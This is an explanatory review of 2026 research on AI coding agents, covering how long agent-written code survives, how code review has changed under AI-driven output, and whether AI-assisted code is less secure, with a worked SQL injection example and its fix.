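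*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined what appears to be the same set of 33,596 agent pull requests and reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that no agent's code needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code. Kraishan counted the commits that touched each pull request's most-changed file in the 90 days after the merge, then divided by the number of lines changed in the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people.

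Most of that advantage comes from dividing by the number of changed lines. The median pull request had 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for humans, so either would typically have drawn two or three follow-up commits. Without the division, Claude Code was negligibly below the human level, and OpenAI's Codex was very slightly above it.

Kraishan also found that commits undoing earlier work followed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's. Kraishan identified these commits by their messages, so some may have undone a different change to the same file.

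Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They compared agents' lines with human lines of the same age in the same project and found a hazard ratio of 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so agents' lines could plausibly have lasted a longer or shorter time than human ones. At the end, 75.8% of the agents' lines were still unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but these raw shares mix projects that rewrite their code at very different speeds. The agents' lines were also younger on average, so developers had had less time to change them.

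The ratio also varied widely between projects. It tended to be higher where maintainers merged a larger share of pull requests without review, rising by about 6% for each 10-percentage-point increase in that share. But this and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation.

In their first study, reported in *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the idea that agent code is "disposable". They followed the lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, using AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. When each pull request counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93), so agents' lines lasted longer than human lines. When each line counted equally, it was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference. In the first 14 days, the period GitClear uses for churn, the ratio was 1.01 even when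 each pull request counted equally.

### One set of code, 88 analyses

These studies differ in both their data and their methods, so comparing them can't show which of the two causes the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues therefore kept the code from their first study, 854,139 lines in all, and varied nine choices that researchers have to make:

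- how to follow a line
- which files to leave out
- whether to count lines, blocks of consecutive lines or pull requests
- whether every edit counts as a change, or only edits that alter the structure of the code
- whether to compare agents' lines with human lines from all projects or only from the same project
- how to calculate the margin of error
- how long to follow the code
- how to decide why somebody made a change
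- how to identify who made it

Combining the first five choices gave 88 analyses. Half concern Devin, and half concern Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers call these four tools supervised because a developer directs them, but could not verify how closely. They then recalculated the margins of error in three ways and tried several observation periods. They studied the last two choices separately.

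| Agents and comparison | Treatment of lines in the margin of error | Agent lines last longer | No clear difference | Agent lines changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all projects | Grouped by project | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised, same project | Grouped by project | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, all projects | Independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Devin, all projects | Grouped by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
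| Devin, all projects | Grouped by project | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, same project | Grouped by project | 0 | 22 | 0 |

For the supervised agents, 42 of the 44 hazard ratios were below 1, meaning that agent code was rewritten at a lower rate than human code, although only 24 were clearly below 1. The only analysis that clearly showed the opposite tracked code by line number. To see how many such results chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the "agent" and "human" labels among the pull requests 500 times. Fewer than 1 in 100 shuffles gave as many results favouring the agents as the real labels did.

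The supervised result applies mostly to Copilot. Developers were about a third less likely to change a Copilot line than a human line in the same project (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.95). The ratios for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were compatible with no difference, and Claude Code contributed only 31 pull requests.

The result also does not show that Copilot writes more durable code than people do. Survival studies include only code that maintainers merged. In Kraishan's data, which also come from AIDev, maintainers merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests and 76% of human ones, so the comparison may leave out more of Copilot's weaker work. Developers may also give Copilot well-defined tasks in parts of a project that rarely change, but the difference remained after adjusting for each file's age and recent history, whether it was new, and whether it contained tests.

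### How one commit can look like thousands of observations

For Devin, the answer depends on how researchers calculate the margin of error. Suppose ten projects each have 1,000 lines by Devin. In nine of them, developers change 200 of Devin's lines, the same share as for human lines. In the tenth, one commit from a formatting tool changes the spacing of all 1,000. In total, 28% of Devin's lines have changed, compared with 20% of the human ones.

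The extra 800 changes came from one person's decision to run one tool, so the 10,000 lines are not independent observations. Statisticians handle this by clustering by project, which here means treating the data as ten results, nine of 20% and one of 100%. The margin of error on the 28% is then about 18 percentage points, and the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the lines were independent, the margin would be less than 1 point, and Devin's code would clearly be less durable.

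The real data contain a smaller case of this kind. In a project called lingo.dev, a single commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin, and this was the first change to each of them. When the researchers counted only edits that altered the code's structure, 17 of the 128 changes remained.

Across all the data, with every line counted once, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90. Its interval was 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent, and about 50 times as wide, 0.43 to 1.89, when they were clustered by project. Clustering also reduced the number of analyses that found Devin's lines changed sooner from 15 of 22 to 3, and about a third of the random shuffles produced at least that many.

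The data on Devin contained little independent information because 42% of its lines came from one pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Developers later changed fewer than 5% of those lines. Excluding that pull request raises Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, though the interval still includes 1. Counting blocks of lines, which gives more weight to Devin's many small contributions, raises the ratio to 1.56. Defensible methods can therefore give conflicting answers about whether Devin's code is rewritten sooner than human code.

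The evidence also doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 projects contained both, so the comparison within projects could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or larger.

Rahman and colleagues also applied approximations of published designs to their own data. With Popescu's design, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 88.6% for Devin and 81.8% for Claude Code, while the percentages for Codex and Copilot were higher than for people. When they compared lines only within the same project, Copilot was the only agent that differed clearly from people, and its lines lasted longer. With Kraishan's design, they found no clear difference for any agent after accounting for the project. Some of the apparent differences between agents are therefore probably due to differences between the projects that use them.

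### Do agents' lines need more bug fixes?

Developers may change AI-written and human-written lines for different reasons even if both last equally long. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines underwent corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals) at a 49% higher rate than human lines (hazard ratio 1.49, interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones.

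The absolute gap is small, about 13 extra lines per thousand. Bug fixes also often change lines that were not faulty. Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit the following month was a fix were about 8% higher. This is a correlation, and the adjustments they list do not include the calendar month, so anything else that changed as agent use spread could have contributed.

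A larger doubt is which changes count as fixes. Xia and Miller sorted commits mainly by their messages and used a language model for unclear cases. One of the two researchers checked 100 commits by hand and agreed closely with the results. But commit messages can be misleading. The message for the restyling commit in lingo.dev began with "fix" because the old style had made an automatic check fail, so a keyword rule counts the commit as a defect repair. Two of the three language models that Rahman and colleagues tested classed it as an improvement.

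When Rahman and colleagues repeated the corrective analysis on their own data, they got a hazard ratio of 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from language models. The estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, but neither differed clearly from it. The 1.37 deserves more weight because the language models agreed with human judgments about as well as two people agreed with each other, while the keyword rules agreed much less. That estimate is compatible with both Xia and Miller's result and no difference.

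The mix of reasons for changes also looked similar. After correcting for the language models' labelling mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of commits fixed a defect, whether they changed human, supervised agents' or Devin's code. In 618 commits that people had labelled by hand, fixes were more common for supervised agents' code (28% against 21%), but the language models' labels showed no such gap in the remaining commits. A modestly higher rate of fixes for agents' code remains plausible.

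### What a surviving line shows

A line of code may last because it is correct and does a job that never changes, because the program never runs it, or because nobody understands it well enough to remove it, as with the ticket company's three-day refund delay. The version history looks the same in all three cases.

The last possibility matters most for AI-written code. If developers understand agents' code less well, they may avoid changing it, which would raise its survival rate. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues considered a related explanation, that agents' code lasts because its defects surface later. They found no sign of this in the reasons for later changes, but they followed the code for about a year at most. Their method also could not detect changes that developers wanted to make but were afraid to.

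How long a line survives depends heavily on which file it is in. In the same study, the researchers tried to predict whether developers would later modify a file containing an agent's changes. Given one file that developers later modified and one that they did not, a simple model that used only each file's size and recent history would identify the modified one about 78% of the time. Models that used the words in the code would do so about 70% of the time. Even a well-written line is likely to change if developers often edit the file, and a badly written one may last because they rarely touch the file it is in.

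A change doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad, either. Developers often edit code because customers use the feature and want more from it. If the ticket company extended refunds to season tickets, it would rewrite code that already worked.

The labels "agent" and "human" are imprecise as well. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged agent pull requests and found that people had also made substantial changes in 22% and had made all the changes in another 6%. In the later study, they found traces of undeclared AI use in about 5.5% of the pull requests that AIDev lists as human. The true share is probably higher, because code pasted from a chatbot usually leaves no trace. This mixing would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

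Survival data are most useful for testing the fear that projects merge agents' code and throw it away within weeks. In the projects Rahman studied, most of the agents' code from the first seven months of 2025 was still there at the end of the year.

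## Can human reviewers keep up with AI-written code?

The main purposes of code review are to find defects before a change is merged and to help reviewers learn about code that somebody else wrote. At a company that set out to double its output with AI, human reviewers did not keep up. Each commented on about as many pull requests as before and approved twice as many without comment, while AI tools took over much of the reviewing. In open source, maintainers merged many changes written by AI agents without a recorded human review in 2025, but this seems to have become much less common by early 2026.

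Sharing knowledge through review matters more when an agent writes the code. Someone who writes a change by hand knows how it works, and a careful reviewer becomes the second person who does. The ticket company's developer had only skimmed the agent's code, so her colleague's review was the first chance for anyone to study the refund logic. He approved the code after asking one question, and nobody learned how it worked.

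### Twice as many pull requests per reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The lead author, He, also led the Cursor study. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, at first Cursor and later mainly Claude Code. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

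By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of active developers had also grown, so there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled (3.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.1). The average change was also longer, and a rough calculation from the company's averages gives about 2.4 times as many changed lines per reviewer.

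The company coped mainly by giving reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the same percentages to a small company shows what happened to the reviewers' work:

| | Before: 100 pull requests, 10 reviewers | After: 310 pull requests, 15 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
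| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the increase was silent approvals, in which the reviewer writes nothing. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests while the total tripled, and each reviewer gave about twice as many as before. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

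A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or discussed it with the author in person. The records don't show how long anyone spent reading. Still, if reviewers had examined twice as many changes with the same care, they would probably have commented more, unless they found less to object to in AI-written changes.

Among the changes that people reviewed, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. Pull requests that went through a review with comments also took longer to finish. Before the surge, nine in ten of them were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank in 2026 because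 fewer changes went through this type of review.

### What a flat revert rate can miss

Despite thinner human review, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work (reverts) fell slightly. Developers who merged an AI-labelled change were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They were busier in general, with no clear extra burden of repairs.

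These measures would detect a large increase in broken releases, but they would miss the ticket company's rounding error. The follow-up measure counts only fixes by the original author, and a different developer fixed the error. He kept most of the change, so there was no revert either. Neither measure can detect a fault that nobody has found yet, or a team's loss of understanding.

The revert rate is also a share of all pull requests, so it can fall while the number of reverts rises, as it did here. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before adopting AI and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

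Bug fixes grew faster than everything else, by an estimated 2.6 times in the same model, which would take them from about 14% of a developer's pull requests to about 20%. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. Part of the increase may not be real, since the researchers sorted pull requests by title and AI tools write more regular titles.

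A flat revert rate might also mean that human review had never prevented many of these defects. He's group cite a 2015 paper titled *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. If that title is true of this company, the main harm from skipping review is lost knowledge, which nobody measured there.

The review figures come from a before-and-after comparison at one company, with no comparison group. The company had generous tool budgets, many new repositories and a public target, so other companies may not see the same surge. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them, but the company took no part in the analysis.

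### Do maintainers review agents' pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

This reflects the projects more than how people treat agents. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agent and human pull requests in their data, people took part in 30.1% of the ag-ent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Many of these projects had little written record of human review for anyone's code. A change that a maintainer reads and merges without comment also counts as unreviewed.

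The comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Excluding those instructions and routine commands to other software, people left 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one, though both figures still include remarks such as "thanks". The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so agents' pull requests may have needed less discussion.

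*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. It compared agents' pull requests with 174,567 human ones from the same group of projects over the same period.

| Who opened the merged pull request | No human feedback except from whoever opened it |
|---|---|
| A person, without a known agent | 20% |
| A person, with an agent | 79% |
| An agent, from its own account | 2% |

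The way GitHub records who did what probably explains why agents' code appears to be ignored when a person submits it but nearly always discussed when the agent does. Maintainers are unlikely to treat the code so differently depending on who submits it. Suppose the ticket company's developer lets the agent open a pull request from its own account and then comments on the code. GitHub records a human reviewing an agent. If she opens the same pull request under her own name, the same check either leaves no record or looks like an author commenting on her own work.

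Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Counting her as the author seems fairer for measuring the spread of knowledge, because her check doesn't teach a second person about the code.

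Gao's group also report that contributors who owned none of the project's existing code received the least review. When they used an agent, 87% of their merged pull requests had no outside human feedback, and the average one was merged after about four hours. Outsiders normally can't merge their own changes, so such quick merges without feedback suggest that many of these contributors were insiders. The researchers determined ownership from who had last edited each line before the project's first agent pull request, and did not link different usernames belonging to the same person. A recent recruit, or a maintainer using a second username, would therefore count as owning no code. Gao's group suggest another possibility, that people used agents mainly for easy tasks.

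Duma and Gao both used the AIDev collection, which covers an early period of agent use, and review habits have changed since then. Agarwal and colleagues downloaded longer project histories and found that more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen close to the level for human-written pull requests, about 14%.

That is the opposite of what happened at the company in He's study, which had a target for merged pull requests and an AI reviewer to fall back on. It also conflicts with a study by Yu's group, cited by Agarwal's group, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects began to require a review while reviewers became less careful.

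### Why AI-written code can get fewer reviews but more rounds

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. Human reviewers' conversations took 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code (about 2.0 rounds compared with 1.76).

An average like this covers only the conversations that took place. Suppose reviewers discuss 60 of every 100 human pull requests and 40 of every 100 agent ones. With Zhong's averages, the human pull requests would get 106 rounds of discussion and the agent ones 79. The agents' code would get less discussion overall, even though the average conversation about it is longer. Reviewers may also choose to discuss the changes that look troublesome, which would make the average conversation longer.

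Agents also continued the discussion after the first human review in two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code, and in hardly any of those about human-written code. Some of the extra rounds are therefore attempts to get an agent to make a correction, so more rounds don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. In another study, one reviewer described trying to coach an author's AI through review comments, but said it failed in the end.

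### What reviewers say has changed

That reviewer was one of 24 developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), a study at a large multinational software company. The researchers recruited most interviewees by starting with the people who had commented on the most pull requests in two large repositories, who were likely to feel the most strain. They then emailed a survey to a random sample of developers who had recently commented on a pull request. About 9% responded, giving 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026. The survey is more representative than the interviews because its sample was random, though people with complaints about review may have been more likely to answer. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools for writing and reviewing code.

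In the survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since developers started writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Respondents also compared how often they met particular problems:

| Problem | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
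| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The code repeated something the project already had | 39% | 26% |
| The same kinds of mistakes kept appearing | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The result on repeated functionality, the ticket company's problem, could still be due to chance, but the other results are statistically firmer. Written descriptions of changes have improved, but more authors can't answer questions about their own changes, which fits the experiments in which people understood AI-written code less well. An AI tool can write a good summary of a change for an author who has never studied it.

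The heavy reviewers who were interviewed sometimes disagreed with the ordinary reviewers who were surveyed. Interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept coming back, while survey respondents more often said that this had become rarer. The interviews help explain how review goes wrong when reviewers are busiest, but they make these failures look more common than they are.

To save time, 57% of respondents had become more selective about what they examined within a pull request. Some (41%) decided at the start whether to review it in depth, wait or skip it. Most (71%) said they now concentrate more on matters such as design and purpose. Interviewees said this was because AI tools clear up many minor faults before a person looks, and because there is no longer time to read everything line by line. A reviewer who works this way might notice that the refund code needs no rounding rule of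 its own, but would probably not notice that the rule is wrong.

### Do reviewers treat AI-written code more strictly?

Human reviewers say they keep up with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. (This is a different group from the Rahman, Begoug and Shihab who studied code survival.) The researchers recruited volunteers by emailing people who had reviewed code in projects with pull requests from AI agents, writing to developers on other established open-source projects, and advertising on LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78% had already reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

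Almost two-thirds of respondents (64.9%) initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they could not resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. Respondents also trusted tests less for AI-written code than for human code. More than half said that working through critical cases in their heads was what usually convinced them to approve AI-written code, about twice as many as for human code.

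Developers may not act on their stated distrust of AI-written code. In an experiment described by Rahman and colleagues, Singh's group showed 385 developers proposed code revisions randomly labelled as human or AI-written. The label had no detectable effect on whether developers accepted a revision, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Judging a single revision is easier than reviewing a whole pull request, and the developers had no stake in the project, so the experiment doesn't settle what maintainers do. It does suggest that stated distrust is a poor safeguard against large, complicated changes, which reviewers report seeing more often.

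The silent approvals at He's company suggest the same thing. Strict standards take time to apply, and a reviewer with twice as many pull requests has less time for each.

### Who pays for the review?

An agent can produce a change in minutes that takes a maintainer an hour to judge. In open source, the contributor who used the agent and the maintainer who reviews the change often don't know each other. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked how reviewers decide which of these contributions deserve their time. The answers appear to come from the same 239 people as the other paper's, so they don't independently confirm its findings.

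Respondents did not reject changes merely because AI had written them. They were willing to review changes that were limited in scope and came with reasons that fitted the project. They also wanted evidence beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. The researchers distinguish this "reviewability" from correctness. A correct change can still be hard to review if nobody can explain why it takes the form it does, because the reviewer then has to work out what the contributor should have known.

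Developers' complaints about "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated material) describe the same imbalance. Baltes, Cheong and Treude analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts and, as Rahman and colleagues report, found that review friction was one of three main themes. In these accounts, contributors work faster but leave maintainers to find out whether the code works. Because the researchers selected posts that discussed slop, their sample can show what people complain about but not how common the problem is.

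Some projects have begun to set rules for AI-assisted contributions. Rahman's group summarise a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Newcomers may also find it harder to get their changes merged. Rahman's group also describe a study by Afroz and colleagues, which followed 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers judge a regular contributor partly by past work, but they have only the pull request to judge a stranger by, and a polished description is no longer evidence that its author took care over the change.

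### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Some companies want to remove people from review altogether. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The Debian project and the security organisation OWASP instead require a person to review every change. The choice depends partly on how well AI reviewers find faults.

To measure what a reviewer misses, researchers need code with known faults. They have started to run such tests on AI reviewers. For example, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) benchmarks review agents on bug detection. But He and colleagues write that the evaluation of these tools has only just begun. By the time of their paper, AI already reviewed 84% of pull requests at the company they studied.

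In everyday use, reviewers like the tools but find them incomplete. Of Newman's respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% said it had made it worse, and 68% said it had made their reviews faster. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. For the same frequency, 42% reported trivial objections and 35% reported inaccurate comments. These figures exclude faults that both the AI and the human reviewer overlooked, including security holes, so respondents could not know how much the tools missed.

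Missing context was one source of bad comments. About a third of respondents said that, half the time or more, AI feedback went wrong because the tool lacked knowledge the team had never written down. Slightly fewer blamed missing context from code or documents outside the pull request. An AI reviewer that sees only the changed refund files can't take into account a rounding rule elsewhere in the project. Teams try to fix this by giving the tool written instructions and access to more of the project, or by running several AI reviewers on one change. Respondents ranked using several reviewers or passes among the more helpful measures, although some interviewees found that the extra reviewers reported the same issues.

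A plausible but wrong comment can also do harm. One interviewee had seen authors introduce new problems by following AI suggestions that made no sense.

GitHub records show what people do with AI review comments, but not whether the comments are right. Duma and colleagues cite an analysis by Sun's group of more than 22,000 AI comments, in which those with a concrete code suggestion were more likely to lead to a change. In Zhong's study, 85% to 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first review. The AI may have found nothing that needed an answer, or developers may have ignored it or made the correction without replying.

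Newman's survey suggests that AI review is not enough to relieve reviewers. People who used it were slightly more likely than others to struggle with the number of reviews. This doesn't show that the tools add to the load, because the busiest reviewers probably turn to AI first. But if the tools removed most of the burden, one would expect their users to report less difficulty than everyone else. Checking AI comments also takes time, and 89% of those who saw such comments on pull requests checked whether they were valid.

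### Can AI review replace shared knowledge?

A comment from an AI reviewer may improve the code, but it doesn't teach a second person on the team about it. In Newman's survey, 62% said reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. One senior reviewer felt like a "pass through" to language models because authors handed his comments straight to their agents. The author then learns little from the correction, and the next pull request may contain the same mistake.

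It is less clear whether reviewers now understand the code less well. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance. AI may help reviewers understand code, since 79% of those who used it for review used it to understand pull requests. But these answers are opinions, and most of Oertel's participants had not noticed a loss of understanding in themselves. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers who work with AI remember more or less about a change afterwards.

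Some interviewees kept reading code by hand for this reason. One had built his own review agent but would not let it run unattended, because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

Other respondents wanted authors to do more of the work. Apart from AI review, the most popular measure in the survey was to expect authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to. Doing this properly requires reading what the agent wrote. If the author instead runs an AI reviewer and passes its comments back to the agent, the code may improve without anyone reading it. At the ticket company, an AI reviewer with access to the whole project might have spotted the duplicate rounding rule, and the agent might have removed it. Customers would then have received the right refunds, but still nobody at the company would have known how the refund code worked.

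## Is AI-written code less secure, and do people notice?

AI models often write code that works but that an attacker can exploit. In September 2026 the best coding agents produced working code for more than four-fifths of the tasks in a demanding security benchmark, but more than half of that working code contained the flaw the benchmark tested for. It is much less certain that people who use AI produce less secure programs than people who don't. The two main experiments, both from 2022, had conflicting results. In one, people with AI wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

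A finished program can be more secure than the code a model wrote for it, because a developer may fix the model's mistakes if she notices them.

### A query that passes its test

Suppose the ticket company wants to look up bookings by surname, and an agent writes this function:

```python
def find_bookings(surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
    return database.execute(query)
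```

The function pastes whatever the user typed into a command for the database. A test searches for "Meyer", gets Meyer's two bookings and passes. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, and the database receives this command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The second condition is always true, so the attacker gets every customer's bookings. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the command. The usual repair is to send the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as part of the command:

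```python
    return database.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

Both versions pass the test with "Meyer". Functional tests check that a program does what it should, whereas a security test has to try something the program should refuse. (A test with the surname O'Brien would have exposed the fault by accident, because the apostrophe breaks the first query.)

### The first measurements

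In 2021, Pearce and colleagues were the first to study the security of code written by GitHub Copilot. They prompted it in situations where a security mistake was possible, and about 40% of its suggestions contained one, according to *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%.

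These figures depend heavily on what researchers ask the AI to write. Sandoval and colleagues also cite a test by Siddiq's group in which Copilot solved general programming exercises, and a scanner found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of the solutions. Few such exercises leave much room for a security mistake. So neither 40% nor 2% is an estimate of how much of a company's AI-written code is vulnerable.

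Neither figure has a human baseline either, and human developers often write insecure code too. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found that 95% of Android apps had vulnerabilities because developers had misused cryptographic functions.

### Two experiments with different answers

Perry's and Sandoval's groups both randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, which gave them a human baseline. Both groups used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding agent.

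| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, of whom 85% were students | 58, nearly all students |
| With AI / without | 33 / 14 | 29 / 29 |
| Tool | A separate window for prompts, from which people copied code | Suggestions while typing, as in Copilot |
| Tasks | Five short, unrelated tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Eleven functions for one shopping-list program in C |
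| Time | Up to two hours, under observation | Two weeks, on their own computers |
| Main measure | Share of answers that were secure | Severe flaws per line of code |

In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with AI gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks:

| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
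| Open files only from one permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, it was easy to make the same mistake as in the ticket company's query. According to the paper's text, 36% of the people with AI wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. But the paper's results table gives the second figure as 21%, or three of 14 people. If the table is right, the difference could easily be due to chance.

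The overall result is also less firm than the paper's summary suggests. Across all the tasks, the odds of a secure answer were about 47% lower with AI after adjustment for experience, but the plausible range runs from 72% lower to 2% higher. None of the differences on individual tasks remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for experience and for testing several tasks. The experiment makes it likely that AI made answers less secure, but the comparison group had only 14 people.

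Sandoval and colleagues instead tested whether AI made code less secure by more than 10%, a margin they borrowed from medical trials. They counted severe flaws per line in functions that compiled and could rule this out, though only narrowly. People with AI had slightly fewer of these flaws per line on average. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* wrongly reports this result as 10% more security bugs with AI, when 10% was the largest increase the researchers were prepared to tolerate.

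### Why the experiments disagree

The kind of task is the most likely explanation. AI made no clear difference on Perry's only C task either. Many security flaws in C come from careless handling of memory, and Sandoval's students made about two severe mistakes of this kind per function, with or without AI help. Perry's other tasks required participants to know about a particular attack or choose a safe library. The AI often picked libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. People without AI had more reason to search the web, where they could find such warnings. Perry and colleagues suggest this explanation for the file task, in which some participants found the safe method while searching.

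The difference in models is a less likely explanation. Sandoval's study used the less powerful model, which one would expect to have done more harm.

The result also depends on whether flaws are counted in total or per function. In Sandoval's study, the AI users completed more of the program, and the functions that compiled contained 451 severe flaws, compared with 290 in the other group. The rate per function was nearly the same (2.21 for AI users and 2.09 for the others). A project that uses AI to write more code at the same flaw rate will have more flaws for an attacker to find.

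Sandoval and colleagues also traced where each flaw in the AI users' code came from. People typed 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model's code was about as flawed as theirs. But each source influenced the other. One common flaw was storing a reference to an item's name instead of a copy, which can leave the program reading memory it has already released. Of the 24 AI users with this flaw, 17 first got it from a suggestion. When a participant made the mistake first, the model often suggested it again elsewhere.

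A model continues the code it is given, so an unsafe query in one file makes a similar query in the next file more likely. Flaws can accumulate this way over repeated edits. Perry and colleagues likewise warn that feeding the AI's earlier output back into it can copy or magnify security problems.

### More confidence, less security

Perry and colleagues asked participants to rate the security of their answers. On every task, people with AI gave higher average ratings than people without it. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code with AI rated its security at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.0 for people who wrote insecure code without AI.

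People who trusted the AI more tended to give less secure answers. On the file task, AI users with insecure answers rated their trust in its security at 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. Only about four AI users gave secure answers on that task, but the pattern was the same on every task. This doesn't show that trust caused the flaws, since people who know more about security may both trust the AI less and write safer code. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the AI's outputs, compared with 25% for those without it.

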